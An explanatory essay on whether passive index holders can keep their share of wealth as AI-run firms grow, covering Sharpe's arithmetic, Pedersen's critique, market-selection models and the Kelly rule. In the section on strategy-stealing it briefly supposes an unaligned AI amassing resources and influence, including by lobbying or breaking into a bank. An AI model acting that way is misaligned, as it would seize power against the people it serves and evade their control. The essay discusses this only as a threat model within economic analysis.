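# Passive index investing as evidence that slow capital can keep its market share

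## Index funds and the question they raise about slow capital

An index fund holds the securities on a published list, usually in proportion to their market value. Its managers make almost no judgments about which companies will do well, yet for decades such funds have matched or beaten most professional investors who choose companies themselves. Savers who hardly think about their investments can therefore keep pace with full-time experts. Some writers on the economics of AI infer that human owners might also keep their share of the world's wealth in an economy where AI systems run the companies, even if no human could follow what those companies were doing.

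Market share here means a holder's wealth share, which is their wealth divided by the wealth of all holders, not a product's share of sales. Slow capital is wealth whose owner rarely makes decisions about it, such as the savings of someone who buys one fund at thirty and next looks at it at sixty. An AI-run firm is a company in which AI systems make most of the business decisions, whoever owns its shares. The owners may all be human, and the inference depends on this, because a slow owner who holds part of an AI-run firm does not have to compete with it.

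The forum post *Keeping capital is the challenge* argues that small investors do well against better-informed hedge funds because they only need to know that they should spread their money widely and hold on. Some of these funds estimate a shop's customer numbers from satellite photographs, or telephone polling stations throughout an election to get the news five minutes early. AI traders would widen this gap in knowledge, but the advice to small investors would stay the same. The danger, according to the post, is that owners might no longer be able to prove that their shares belong to them.

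In June 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel applied the idea to history by asking why the Rockefellers' descendants don't own everything by now. Part of his answer is that nobody could buy the whole economy a century ago. A small fraction of firms went on to produce most of the value, and a family that missed them fell behind. He suggested that with an index fund, the heirs might be trillionaires. This is conjecture, and it explains only part of the decline. His guest, the economist Phil Trammell, pointed out that rich families also left money to children who squandered it and to foundations that spent it, which an index fund would not have prevented.

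The question matters because some proposals for supporting people after AI takes their jobs depend on the answer. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) describes universal basic capital, in which the government gives each citizen assets, such as shares in an index fund, and the citizen lives on the dividends. Whether that income keeps up with the rest of the economy depends on what happens to passive owners' share of wealth.

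### What an index fund holds

A share, or stock, is a unit of ownership in a company. Common stockholders can vote at shareholder meetings and receive dividends, the part of its profits that the company pays out. In a bankruptcy, bondholders and preferred stockholders collect first, and common stockholders get whatever remains, which may be nothing, according to *Stocks*, a guide from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator.

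A company's market value is its share price multiplied by the number of its shares. An index measures the performance of a basket of securities, and most of the indexes that matter here weight each company by market value. Take a market of three companies and a fund with $10 million to invest:

| Company | Shares | Price | Market value | Weight | The fund buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 million | $60 | $600 million | 60% | 100,000 shares |
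| B | 5 million | $60 | $300 million | 30% | 50,000 shares |
| C | 100 million | $1 | $100 million | 10% | 1,000,000 shares |

The fund ends up with exactly 1% of every company. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on index funds notes that the Dow Jones Industrial Average instead weights companies by share price. That rule would give A and B equal weight, although A is worth twice as much.

A fund that weights companies by market value doesn't have to trade to keep matching its index when prices change. Suppose that A's price doubles. A is now worth $1,200 million and the whole market $1,600 million, so A's weight rises from 60% to 75%. The fund's stake in A has also doubled, from $6 million to $12 million, which is 75% of its new total of $16 million. Its managers need to trade only when a company joins or leaves the index, when a company issues or buys back shares, when dividends arrive, or when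 customers put money in or take it out.

Real funds come close to this. Vanguard, a large American fund company, runs a fund that tracks the whole US stock market. The fund's 2026 fact sheet lists 3,531 stocks, compared with 3,482 in the index, and an annual turnover rate of 2.6%. Turnover is the share of a portfolio that managers replace in a year, so at this rate they would take almost four decades to replace all of it.

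Passive investing still involves some decisions. The prospectus for the Vanguard fund describes its target as 100% of the "investable" US market, and the company that publishes the index decides what counts as investable. Here it means stocks that trade regularly on the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq, which excludes private companies, however valuable. Other investors also set the prices that determine each stock's weight.

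The market portfolio is all the securities in a market, each in proportion to its total value. Passive investors own that portfolio and trade only when its make-up changes. Active managers hold a different portfolio because of a judgment about prices, and they pay for research and more frequent trading. The two groups together own the whole market, and passive investors earn the market return before costs, so active managers as a group can also earn only the market return before costs.

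### Copying a strategy

AI safety research has a more general version of the idea that slow owners can keep up. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considered a world in which humans control 99% of all resources and unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with those of the people around it, controls 1%. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI. If every group can do what the AI does with equal success, each should expect to end up with as much as the AI, and humans together should expect to keep 99%. The argument comes from the researcher Jessica Taylor, and Christiano named its premise, that humans can copy the AI's strategy equally well, the strategy-stealing assumption.

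That premise, the strategy-stealing assumption, is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a corresponding strategy that captures about as much *flexible influence*. Flexible influence is useful for many different goals, so its holders can decide later what to do with it. Humans need this more than an AI with a fixed aim does, because they have not worked out what they want in the long run. Copying therefore works best when the strategy is to gather resources such as money and computers, because these help with nearly any goal and almost anyone can use a good plan for acquiring them.

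The word "stealing" comes from game theory. If the second player had a winning strategy in a symmetric game where an extra move never hurts, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if she were second. Both players would win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists. The proof doesn't involve watching an opponent and imitating him. Christiano relied on this point when Wei Dai, a persistent critic in the comments on the post, objected that an unaligned AI might follow a plan too subtle for humans to observe or understand. Christiano replied that he imagined the humans' AI using whatever procedure the rival had used to find its plan, without observing the plan itself.

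The reply shows that the assumption is a strong one, because it requires humans to have an AI that is as capable as the rival and works faithfully for them. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, added that Taylor's argument applies to zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, but that real conflicts are not zero-sum, because a group that threatens to destroy things can extract concessions out of proportion to its size. Christiano himself offered the assumption as a premise for other arguments and listed ways it could fail, including that humans want things besides influence.

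He does not use index funds as evidence for it. The resemblance arises because every share has an owner, so all investors' holdings together make up the market portfolio. A passive holder who owns 1% of each company therefore holds the same mix of shares as all investors combined, with each investor's choices weighted by the money behind them. The passive holder has in effect copied the average strategy without learning any single investor's strategy.

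Suppose that in the three-company market an AI-run firm invests $100 million, a tenth of the total, and puts all of it into A because it foresees that A will double. The passive holder has $10 million, and other active investors own the remaining $890 million. When A doubles, the AI-run firm's share of wealth rises from 10% to 12.5%. The passive holder now has $16 million out of $1,600 million, which is still 1%. The other active investors fall from 89% to 86.5%, so the AI-run firm's entire gain in share comes from them.

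So the passive holder kept his share against a better-informed rival with no AI of his own. Christiano's argument requires humans to have one. But under the strategy-stealing assumption humans do as well as the AI, while the passive holder only matched the average investor and fell behind the AI-run firm. An index fund also copies only the ownership of listed shares. If an AI gains influence by founding a company, lobbying a ministry or breaking into a bank, no fund offers its customers a proportional share of that influence.

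### The share equation

A passive holder's share of wealth is H/W, where H is the holder's wealth and W is everyone's. For small yearly changes, the share's growth rate is the growth rate of H minus that of W, so the holder can fall behind because H grows slowly or because W grows quickly.

To keep things simple, let all wealth consist of ownership in firms, which leaves out houses and land. Over a year existing wealth earns a return R. Its owners spend a fraction s̄ of it on average, and new wealth amounting to a fraction n of the total appears in other people's hands. W then grows at R − s̄ + n. The holder earns the same R, less costs c and a coverage gap k, spends a fraction s, and loses a fraction d to seizure or diversion. H grows at R − c − k − s − d. Subtracting one from the other gives the share equation:

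growth of wealth share = − c − k − n − (s − s̄) − d

The terms are these:

- c is fees and trading losses: what the fund company charges, plus what the holder loses to better-informed traders whenever the fund has to buy or sell.
- k is the coverage gap, the return that the holder misses because some existing firms are not in the index. It is negative in years when the missing firms do worse than the rest.
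- n is new wealth that goes to others, as a fraction of all wealth. Founders' shares in new companies belong here, and so do savings out of wages. The equation describes a holder who has no such income; one who still earns a wage and invests part of it claims some of n.
- s − s̄ is the holder's spending rate less the average spending rate, both as fractions of wealth. A thrifty holder makes this term negative, and his share can then rise.
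- d is loss by seizure or diversion that other owners do not bear, for example when managers or a government take what belongs to small shareholders and leave large ones alone.

The return R has dropped out, so faster growth does not by itself shrink a passive holder's share. If the economy grows at 30% a year instead of 3%, his holdings grow along with everyone else's. Fast growth can reduce his share only through the five terms, for instance if most of it occurs in firms outside the index.

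*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel, gives a similar list of conditions. According to the essay, income inequality after full automation would settle at a constant, very high level if everyone paid the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Equal returns correspond to c and k together being zero, equal saving to s − s̄ being zero, and the absence of shocks to d being zero. The share equation has no separate term for taxes, but a tax that takes more from one owner than from another works like extra spending. The list omits new wealth, n, because the essay describes a world in which wages have become negligible and the entrepreneurs are machines that somebody owns. Until such a world arrives, n reduces existing owners' share.

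Keeping a constant share is also a modest goal, because it only preserves the existing distribution of wealth. Trammell imagines that every American's wealth consists of shares in one fund that owns all the capital in the world. If income then came entirely from capital, the US Gini coefficient for income, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75, the current coefficient for wealth. Someone who started with no wealth would still have none, and as of 2022 some 42% of Americans owned no stocks.

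Suppose that fees and trading losses cost a holder 0.1 percentage points (10 basis points) a year, the coverage gap is 0.3 points, new wealth going to others is 1 point, and the holder's extra spending is 2 points, roughly the position of someone who lives on dividends while other owners reinvest theirs. Suppose also that none of the holder's wealth is seized. These figures are only illustrative, and later sections estimate each term. Together they reduce the holder's share by 3.4% a year, so a holder who starts with 1% of all wealth has about 0.5% after 20 years and 0.25% after 40.

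He may not notice that his share is shrinking. If total wealth grows by 5% a year, his own still grows by about 1.4%, so after those first 20 years he is a third richer even though his share has halved.

The half-life depends on which drains are present. It would be 49 years without the extra spending, and nearly 700 years with only fees and trading losses. Comparisons between index funds and active managers mainly measure those two costs.

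## Why active managers as a group cannot beat the market

In 1991 the Nobel laureate William Sharpe argued that the average actively managed dollar earns exactly what the average passively managed dollar earns before costs, and less after costs. Investors who try to beat the market must therefore, as a group, do worse than investors who simply own it. White, Ragulin and Haghani (2023), in *Sharpe's Arithmetic and the Risk Matters Hypothesis*, call this perhaps the strongest argument to date for index investing.

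Sharpe counted everyone who doesn't hold the market portfolio as active. This is a wider group than the professionals usually called active managers. It includes investors who may have no opinion about prices, such as a founder who keeps her shares to stay in control, an employee who never got round to selling his, and a pension fund that buys bonds to match the pensions it owes.

### The derivation

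Suppose that passive investors own a fraction p of the market at the start of a year and active investors own the rest, 1 − p. Every share has an owner, so the return on the whole market, Rm, is the average of the two groups' returns, weighted by how much money each group has:

Rm = p × Rp + (1 − p) × Ra

Here Rp is the passive investors' return and Ra the active investors' return, both before costs. Passive investors hold the market portfolio, so Rp equals Rm. Putting Rm in place of Rp and subtracting p × Rm from both sides leaves:

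(1 − p) × Rm = (1 − p) × Ra

So the active group's return before costs, Ra, equals the market return, Rm, whatever the size of the passive group, as long as some active investors remain. Active investors as a group also have higher costs than passive investors, so their return after costs must be lower.

In a simple example, the market consists of a chipmaker worth $60 million and a railway worth $40 million. An index holder has $20 million and splits it 60:40 between the two. Two active managers, Ana and Ben, manage $40 million each. Ana prefers the chipmaker, so she puts $36 million into it and $4 million into the railway. Ben is the only other investor, so he must hold the remaining $12 million of the chipmaker and $28 million of the railway. Over the year, the chipmaker returns 20% and the railway loses 5%. The index holder pays a fee of 0.1% of starting wealth, while Ana's and Ben's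 customers pay 1%.

| | Chipmaker | Railway | Gain | Return before fees | Return after fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index holder | $12m | $8m | $2m | 10% | 9.9% |
| Ana | $36m | $4m | $7m | 17.5% | 16.5% |
| Ben | $12m | $28m | $1m | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Ana and Ben together | $48m | $32m | $8m | 10% | 9% |
| Whole market | $60m | $40m | $10m | 10% | |

Before fees, Ana beat the index holder by 7.5 percentage points, and Ben trailed him by the same amount. If the railway had done better than the chipmaker, Ben would have beaten the index holder and Ana would have trailed him, but their average return would still have matched the market's.

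This argument holds even if prices are wrong. The chipmaker may have been far too cheap in January, and Ana may have known it, but her extra gain still came from Ben. Under the efficient markets hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect the available information, she could only have been lucky. John Bogle, the founder of Vanguard, pointed out that the case for indexing doesn't depend on that theory. In a passage White and colleagues quote, he wrote that investors as a group fall short of the market by precisely their costs, however efficient or inefficient the market is. Likewise, the AI-run firm's foresight in the three-company market cost the passive holder nothing.

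Sharpe's result applies to active investors as a group, so a particular manager could still beat the market for thirty years if other active investors did badly enough to offset her gains. Professional managers could even beat it as a class, at the expense of amateurs. A survey in which fund managers beat the market before fees doesn't refute Sharpe, because it leaves out most of the people he counted as active. Many surveys also report the median manager's return, or weight tiny and huge funds equally, whereas Sharpe's claim is about the average actively managed dollar.

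The index holder's share of wealth also depends on what happens to the fees. His share of the three investors' money rises from 20% to 20.1% because Ana's and Ben's customers paid more in fees than he did. But if the people who received the fees save every cent, total wealth including those savings is $110 million, and the index holder owns 19.98% of it. He has become richer relative to the active managers' customers, but not relative to the managers.

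### What active investing costs

Kenneth French, another finance economist, estimated how much extra investors pay for active management in his 2008 presidential address to the American Finance Association. Geoffrey Warren, a critic of Sharpe's argument, describes the method in an article on the investment site Alpha Architect. French added up what investors in US stocks paid in mutual fund expenses, hedge fund fees, institutions' management costs and trading costs, then subtracted an estimate of what passive investing would have cost. From 1980 to 2006, the difference averaged 0.67% of the market's value each year. French estimated that paying this indefinitely would cost about 10% of the market's total value, or roughly fifteen years of the annual difference.

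French could treat that spending as active investors' net loss only by assuming that, on balance, no money passes between passive and active investors. If active investors gain money from passive investors, they recover part of what they spend. French also acknowledged that the spending may benefit the public. Research makes prices more accurate, and passive investors benefit from this without paying for the research.

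The cost of active investing has fallen a little. Kadan and Manela (2026), in *The Value of Information*, extended French's series and found an average of 0.50% for 2003–2024. They also tried to measure the most that all this research could earn. In their models, informed traders profit from people who trade for other reasons, such as needing cash. These uninformed traders lose a little whenever their orders push the price against them. An observer can't tell which orders are theirs, but informed traders hide by spreading their orders smoothly over time, so the jerky minute-by-minute movements must come from the uninformed traders. Kadan and Manela therefore multiplied each minute's price change by that minute's net buying and added up the results for 8,300 US stocks.

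Kadan and Manela found that information on an average stock was worth about $13,700 a day, or 0.04% of the market's value a year across all stocks. Investors were apparently paying more than ten times as much to search for information as it could bring in. They call this a puzzle and discuss many possible explanations, including that managers provide services other than stock-picking. Their estimate covers only trading in shares already on the market, so it leaves out what investors make by buying new shares at a discount before they are listed, which matters for the main objection to Sharpe.

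### Passive investors have to trade too

In *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, Pedersen (2018) argued that Sharpe's equality fails because the market portfolio keeps changing. He pointed out that people use "passive" to mean either holding everything at its market weight or never trading, and that these are the same only if the make-up of the market never changes. Pedersen, a finance professor, disclosed that he is also a principal at AQR, an investment management firm.

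Pedersen considered an investor who bought the entire US stock market in 1926, never traded again and did not reinvest dividends. Within ten years his portfolio had shrunk to about 60% of the market, because companies kept issuing shares that he didn't buy. By the time Pedersen was writing, his share was almost 10%, and it was that large only because of old giants such as Standard Oil, General Electric and Coca-Cola. So an owner of slow capital needs somebody to buy new shares for him if he is to keep his share of the market.

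Pedersen estimated how much trading this takes. From 1926 to 2015, changes in the number of shares outstanding averaged 7.6% of the US stock market's value a year. New listings, later share issues, delistings and buybacks made up 5.3 percentage points of this. The remainder includes mergers, which may not require trading. Investors who reinvest their dividends, which averaged another 4.2%, also have to trade to do so. For bonds, the figure comparable to the 7.6% is about 20%, because bonds mature and borrowers issue new ones. Index funds usually report much lower turnover, such as 2.6% for Vanguard's total market fund. But American funds report only the smaller of their purchases and sales, and leave out some kinds of transaction.

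A passive investor loses money by trading with people who know more. Pedersen's main example is the initial public offering (IPO), in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time. Suppose passive investors own half the market, so they ask for half of every offering. Two companies each offer 100 shares at $10, but one company's shares are worth $12 and the other's are worth $8.

Active investors ask for 150 shares of the good company and passive investors ask for 50. Only 100 shares are available, so everyone gets half of what they asked for. The passive investors receive 25 shares at $10 and have to buy another 25 on the market at $12. Active investors don't want the bad company, so the passive investors get all 50 shares they asked for at $10. In total, they pay $1,050 for shares worth $1,000. If they had received all 50 shares of each company at $10, they would have paid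 $1,000 and lost nothing.

Pedersen roughly estimated the size of such effects. New listings amount to 1.2% of the market a year, and IPO shares have typically sold at a discount of 10–20%, so an informed buyer could gain about 0.18% a year over a passive one. Later share issues add about 0.06%. For funds that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, he cites an estimate that traders who anticipate changes to the index cost investors 0.21–0.28% a year. A fund can match the index perfectly and still bear this cost, because the index's return is calculated from the same unfavourable prices.

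These numbers are an imperfect guide to changes in wealth share because an IPO discount is mostly a transfer from the company's earlier owners to whoever gets the shares. An index fund that buys at a fair price the next day misses that gain but doesn't lose money. It loses money if it receives too many bad offerings, as in the example, or pays more than the shares are worth.

Sharpe recognized part of the problem in a footnote. He assumed that passive managers buy before the period begins and sell after it ends, and added that active managers may gain from them when they do trade. Pedersen accepts that the equality is correct for a fixed set of securities over a single period. But someone who saves for forty years has to trade between periods, which is when the losses occur.

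### How much of Sharpe's result survives

The equality before costs is only approximate, then. Whether active investors still lose after costs depends on the size of the numbers.

Suppose that index holders own 40% of the market and lose 0.25% of their wealth to other investors each year, about the middle of the range for the S&P 500. The other investors own 60% of the market, so they gain 0.17% of their wealth and are 0.42 percentage points ahead of index holders before costs. But they also bear the entire extra cost of active investing, which Kadan and Manela put at 0.50% of the whole market. That is 0.83% of these investors' wealth, so they finish about 0.4 percentage points behind index holders.

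The 40% does not affect the ranking, because the 0.42 and the 0.83 both come from dividing by the same 60%. Active investors as a group come out ahead only if the percentage that index holders lose is greater than the extra cost of active investing as a percentage of the whole market. These figures are currently 0.25% and 0.50%, so Sharpe's second claim holds for large American companies, though by about half the margin he would have expected. The claim is less secure for small companies. Pedersen cites losses of 0.38–0.77% a year for the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, which could be enough to reverse the order.

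The margin could also shrink as index funds grow. The 0.50% would fall because fewer investors would pay for active management, and Pedersen expects passive investors' losses to rise. In a simple model with invented but plausible numbers, he assumes that passive investors buy 40% of the shares in an index that covers half of all securities. Active investors then earn 0.49 percentage points a year more than passive ones before fees. This advantage falls to 0.22 points if the index covers 80% of securities, but it grows as passive investors buy a larger fraction of the shares. Pedersen concludes that passive investing will keep growing but stop short of 100%. He also agrees that low-cost index funds are extremely useful, especially for individuals, and that active funds' fees have on average cancelled any advantage they had.

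A passive holder loses little from trading alone. If he lost 0.25% a year to better-informed traders, and nothing to any other cause, he would take 277 years to lose half his share of wealth.

Diego Costa's blog post for the CFA Institute, *From Sharpe to Pedersen* (2025), takes the objection further, arguing that active managers create wealth by moving money from companies that waste it to companies that can use it well. Costa adapts Warren Buffett's parable of a family that owns every company in the country. One cousin sells his stake in a business that is burning cash, another funds a better one, and the whole family ends up richer. This may well be true, but as Costa says, the cousins who own index funds get richer too. Better use of capital raises everyone's return, and a gain that everyone shares drops out of the share equation. When a reader asked how investors in active funds would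 beat the market, Costa answered that he wasn't claiming they necessarily would, and that it was an empirical question.

### Two further arguments

Warren (2021), in *Active Investing as a Negative Sum Game*, doubts that Sharpe's result is much help to investors deciding whether to hire a manager. In the longer version at Alpha Architect, he starts from a 1980 theory by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz that people will pay for research only if it brings them higher returns before costs. If active investors earned nothing extra, they would be foolish to continue, and Warren finds it hard to believe that so many people are deluded. He adds that mutual funds seem to have earned somewhat more than the market before fees.

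Both observations are compatible with Sharpe's arithmetic. Investors who do research can earn more than the market if other active investors earn less, and those others may be amateurs or institutions with their own reasons to trade. Warren doubts that private investors in America have enough money to supply all the gains. But he grants that if an index covers the whole market and passive investors hold it continuously, everyone else together must hold the market too. His remaining objection on this point is that real indexes are incomplete. The widely used MSCI world indexes, for instance, cover about 85% of the shares that investors could buy in their markets.

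Warren's more original point is that investors may want something other than the highest return. A pension fund that has promised to pay fixed sums in twenty years may sensibly hold more long-term bonds than the market does. If those bonds return less than average, the fund counts as a loser under Sharpe's method, although it got the safety it wanted. This is a fair criticism of using returns to judge whether investors are well off. It has less force on the question of who ends up owning what, because a fund that accepts lower returns for safety will still own a smaller share of total wealth.

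White and colleagues extend Sharpe's argument from returns to risk. Ana has 90% of her portfolio in the chipmaker, compared with 60% for the market, so she is making a bet of 30 percentage points on it. Ben has 30% in the chipmaker, which is exactly the opposite bet. Let σm² be the variance of the market's return, a standard measure of how widely it swings, let σa² be the variance of the bet, and let ρ be the correlation between the two. Then:

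Ana's variance = σm² + σa² + 2ρσmσa

Ben's variance = σm² + σa² − 2ρσmσa

The last terms cancel in the average, leaving σm² + σa². This is always more than the market's own variance, so active investors on average take more risk than the market for the same return before costs. White and colleagues built random portfolios of 5 to 100 stocks, which had 4–30% more risk than the market. A set of real funds with about 200 stocks each had 7.4% more. An investor who expects the market to return 4 percentage points more than a safe asset would want a 4.4-point margin over that asset from a portfolio with 10% more risk.

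The extra risk gives each active investor a wide range of possible outcomes, while the index holder's share hardly moves. It doesn't change how much active investors own together, since Ana's winnings are Ben's losses. White and colleagues leave aside investors, such as Warren's pension fund, who trade to pass a risk to someone better able to bear it. The fund's long-term bonds may swing more than the market portfolio, but they swing in step with the pensions it has to pay, so they are the safer choice for the fund.

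## Whether better investors drive out a holder of the whole market

Sharpe's arithmetic covers a single period, but wealth compounds. An investor who earns slightly higher returns than others each year has more to invest the next, so she might eventually own nearly everything, including the index holder's share.

Economists have long expected better investors to gain wealth at the expense of worse ones. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) trace the idea to writers of the 1950s such as Milton Friedman, who argued that firms that act as if they maximize profits gain resources and the rest lose them. In 1964 Paul Cootner applied it to finance, arguing that traders who forecast prices better than average would accumulate wealth and that prices would come to reflect their forecasts. Blume and Easley use the term "market selection hypothesis" for the claim that markets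 move wealth towards people who make better decisions. In the models economists built to test this hypothesis, an investor who holds the whole market neither gains nor loses share, even though the hypothesis seems to imply that slow capital would lose it.

### The constant-share theorem

*Market Selection and Survival of Investment Strategies* (Amir, Evstigneev and colleagues, 2002) models a market with a fixed supply of several assets. Each asset lasts one period, pays a random amount and is then replaced by an identical one. Investors reinvest all their wealth every period and cannot borrow or sell assets they don't own. Their only decision is how to divide their money among the assets.

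Let r be an investor's share of total wealth, and let b1, b2 and so on be her budget shares, the fractions of her wealth that she puts into each asset. Demand sets the prices. Whatever money investors put into an asset buys the entire supply of it, so asset 1's weight in the market portfolio, q1, is the average of all investors' budget shares for asset 1, weighted by their wealth. The investor supplied b1 × r of that money, so she owns a fraction b1 × r / q1 of the asset. Let R1 be the fraction of the whole market's payoff that comes from asset 1. Her share of wealth in the next period is then:

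r′ = R1 × (b1 × r / q1) + R2 × (b2 × r / q2) + …

An index holder's budget shares equal the market weights, so b1 = q1, b2 = q2 and so on. These cancel, which leaves:

r′ = (R1 + R2 + …) × r = r

The proof requires only that the fractions R1, R2 and so on add up to one, which they do because together they make up the whole payoff. It doesn't depend on probabilities or on the other investors' strategies, so the index holder keeps his share even if a rival knows every payoff in advance.

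The index investor's own purchases affect the prices he is trying to match. Amir and colleagues solve this problem by having him copy the average budget shares of all the other investors, weighted by their wealth, because adding money in the same proportions doesn't change the proportions. But he has to decide after everyone else, knowing what they have just done, which is a considerable advantage for an investor who is meant to be slow.

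He needs the privilege only because the assets expire and he has to buy a new portfolio every period. Ordinary shares don't expire, and in *Globally Evolutionarily Stable Portfolio Rules*, Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé extended the model to assets that pay dividends and can be resold. The proof still holds if R1 is redefined as the fraction of next period's total wealth that comes from asset 1, counting both dividends and resale value.

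In this version everyone spends the same fraction of their wealth each period. The number of shares is fixed and investors can sell only to one another, so their total spending equals the total dividends. An index holder with 20% of every company receives 20% of the dividends and does 20% of the spending. He can therefore keep his share without ever trading or looking at a price.

### A skilled trader, an unskilled trader and an index holder

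Suppose a market has two one-period assets and total wealth of $100 million. In each period one asset pays $100 million and the other pays nothing. Asset 1 pays with probability 0.6. A skilled trader has $40 million and splits it 60/40 between asset 1 and asset 2. An unskilled trader also has $40 million but splits it 40/60. The index holder has the remaining $20 million.

The two traders together put $40 million into each asset, so the index holder puts $10 million into each, for a total of $50 million per asset. The skilled trader puts $24 million into asset 1 and owns 48% of it. The unskilled trader puts in $16 million and owns 32%, and the index holder owns 20%. If asset 1 pays, these percentages become their shares of total wealth. If asset 2 pays, the skilled trader has 32%, the unskilled trader has 48% and the index holder still has 20%.

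Suppose asset 1 pays first. The traders now put $41.6 million into asset 1 and $38.4 million into asset 2, so the index holder divides his money 52/48. Whenever asset 1 pays, the ratio of the skilled trader's wealth to the unskilled trader's rises by half, and whenever asset 2 pays, it falls by a third. If asset 1 pays in exactly 60% of periods, their shares develop like this:

| Periods | Skilled trader | Unskilled trader | Index holder | Asset 1's weight in the market |
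|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| 20 | 66.8% | 13.2% | 20% | 56.7% |
| 50 | 78.6% | 1.4% | 20% | 59.7% |
| 100 | 79.98% | 0.02% | 20% | 60.0% |

All of the skilled trader's gains come from the unskilled trader. Once the unskilled trader has almost nothing left, those gains stop, because the index holder and the skilled trader then own the same mix of assets.

The index holder's timing would matter here because the assets last only one period. If he were a period late and still divided his money 50/50 after asset 1 had paid once, he would lose about 0.5% of his share on average in the next period. With long-lived stocks, the delay would not reduce his share, because their weights in his portfolio move with their prices.

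### The Kelly rule

For each outcome, the skilled trader bets a share of the budget equal to the outcome's probability, whatever odds the market offers. This is the Kelly rule, from a 1956 paper by John Kelly. For assets in general, the rule is to divide wealth in proportion to each asset's expected share of the market's total payoff.

At the opening prices, a small trader who put everything into asset 1 could expect to gain 20% a period, compared with 4% under the Kelly rule, but she would lose everything the first time asset 2 paid. Long-run survival depends on the average logarithm of returns, which accounts for how losses compound. The Kelly rule makes this average as high as possible once prices reflect the true chances.

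Bradford DeLong and colleagues argued in 1991 that overconfident traders could survive as a group, because a lucky few would grow rich fast enough to make up for the losses of the rest. Blume and Easley replied that this argument holds only with an infinite number of traders. If a million people each bet everything they have in every round, each on a separate coin with a 0.6 chance of winning, the expected number with any money left after 28 rounds is less than one.

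Amir and colleagues' main result is that a Kelly investor eventually owns the whole market if her portfolio keeps differing from the other investors' combined portfolio. An index holder prevents this by keeping his initial share of the market. The Kelly investor can at most acquire the rest, and as she does, market prices approach the Kelly proportions.

### What the index holder copies

Hens and Schenk-Hoppé (2003), in *Evolutionary Stability of Portfolio Rules in Incomplete Markets*, wrote that the rule of buying the market portfolio "always imitates the best portfolio rule and survives". As the most successful investor grows richer, her choices have more influence on prices and therefore on the market weights, which the index holder copies. In the example, his portfolio moved from 50/50 to 60/40 although he never made a forecast.

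But "always" is too strong. At first the index holder copied the average of a good strategy and a bad one, and he came close to the good one only after the unskilled trader had lost most of his money. The index holder began with half as much wealth as the skilled trader and ended with a quarter as much. In Hens and Schenk-Hoppé's own proposition, which is more exact, the index holder's share is constant, so he neither disappears nor takes over.

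"The best strategy" also means the best one that somebody in the market is using. Blume and Easley show that if no trader knows the true probabilities and all are equally patient, prices move towards the beliefs of the trader who is least wrong. The index holder then copies that trader's remaining errors too.

Copying whichever investor has the best record so far can lead to ruin. Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, gives an example in which two outcomes alternate. One trader always gives the first outcome a one-third chance, and the other always gives it two thirds. The second trader pulls ahead whenever the first outcome occurs, and the other outcome brings them level again. A third trader copies the leader, or splits the difference when they are level, so he adopts the second trader's forecast just before it does badly. Over every two periods he loses a quarter of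 his wealth relative to each of them. If he began level with them, he would have less than 6% of either trader's wealth after 20 periods, even with no trading costs. An index holder in the same market would keep his share, because he copies everyone at once in proportion to their wealth.

### When accurate beliefs win

The traders described so far follow fixed rules. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) instead considered people who choose what to buy and how much to save according to their beliefs and patience. They proved that beliefs and patience alone determine who survives, regardless of attitudes to risk, when markets are complete and total output stays within fixed limits. A complete market lets people bet on or insure against every possible event.

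For repeated independent events, Blume and Easley combine the two qualities in a survival index:

survival index = log(discount factor) − error in beliefs

The discount factor measures patience. Someone with a factor of 0.9 values a benefit next period at 90% of the same benefit now. The error in beliefs is the relative entropy, which measures how far a person's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero when they are correct. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses their whole share.

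In the two-asset example, the unskilled trader's error is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.6), or about 0.081. If the two traders are equally patient, he disappears. But the result can change if they differ in patience. If both have logarithmic utility, a standard assumption, each spends a constant fraction of their wealth. A skilled trader with a discount factor of 0.90 then spends 10% of her wealth each period. If the unskilled trader spends less than about 2.4%, his survival index is higher than hers and he drives her out, even though he is always wrong about the odds.

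An index holder acts as if the market's forecast were always correct. Massari examined such a trader in a market where everyone is equally patient and has the same attitude to risk. If everyone has logarithmic utility, the index holder's share stays constant. If everyone is less averse to risk than logarithmic utility implies, the other traders save more to place bets that each considers bargains. The index holder sees no bargains, saves less, and eventually loses his whole share. If everyone is more averse to risk, the others save less and he eventually holds the whole market. These outcomes arise if the other traders keep overtaking one another forever, and they result entirely from differences in saving.

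### When accurate beliefs lose

If markets are incomplete, the better-informed trader may have no way to bet on what she knows. Blume and Easley describe a market with only one asset, which doubles the buyer's money. An accurate trader expects it to double, and an optimist always expects it to triple. The optimist saves more because he thinks the reward is greater. The accurate trader's share of their combined wealth falls from half at the first date to 2.5% by the tenth. She would like to bet that the asset will not triple, but nobody sells a security that pays out in that event. In a more complicated version, adding such a security lets her survive and drives the optimist out.

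The theorem can also fail if the economy grows fast enough. When total output grows without limit, survival also depends on how willing people are to postpone consumption as they become richer, so a trader with worse beliefs can win. *Selection in asset markets* finds that even in a simple market for bets, the best-informed trader wins if everyone invests constant fractions of their wealth and consumes at the same rate, but prices may settle at levels that don't reflect that trader's beliefs if people's portfolios depend on prices.

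The constant-share theorem is sturdier on all these points. Amir and colleagues' proof works in incomplete markets and at any rate of growth, because it doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs being correct or on the right investor winning. It depends on different assumptions, and each of them sets one term of the share equation to zero:

| Assumption | What can go wrong | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone saves the same fraction of their wealth | The holder spends more than the average owner | s − s̄ |
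| Every investor can buy every asset | Some valuable firms are closed to him | k |
| The set of assets is fixed | New firms appear, and other people own them | n |
| Trading costs nothing | He pays fees, or worse prices than other traders | c |
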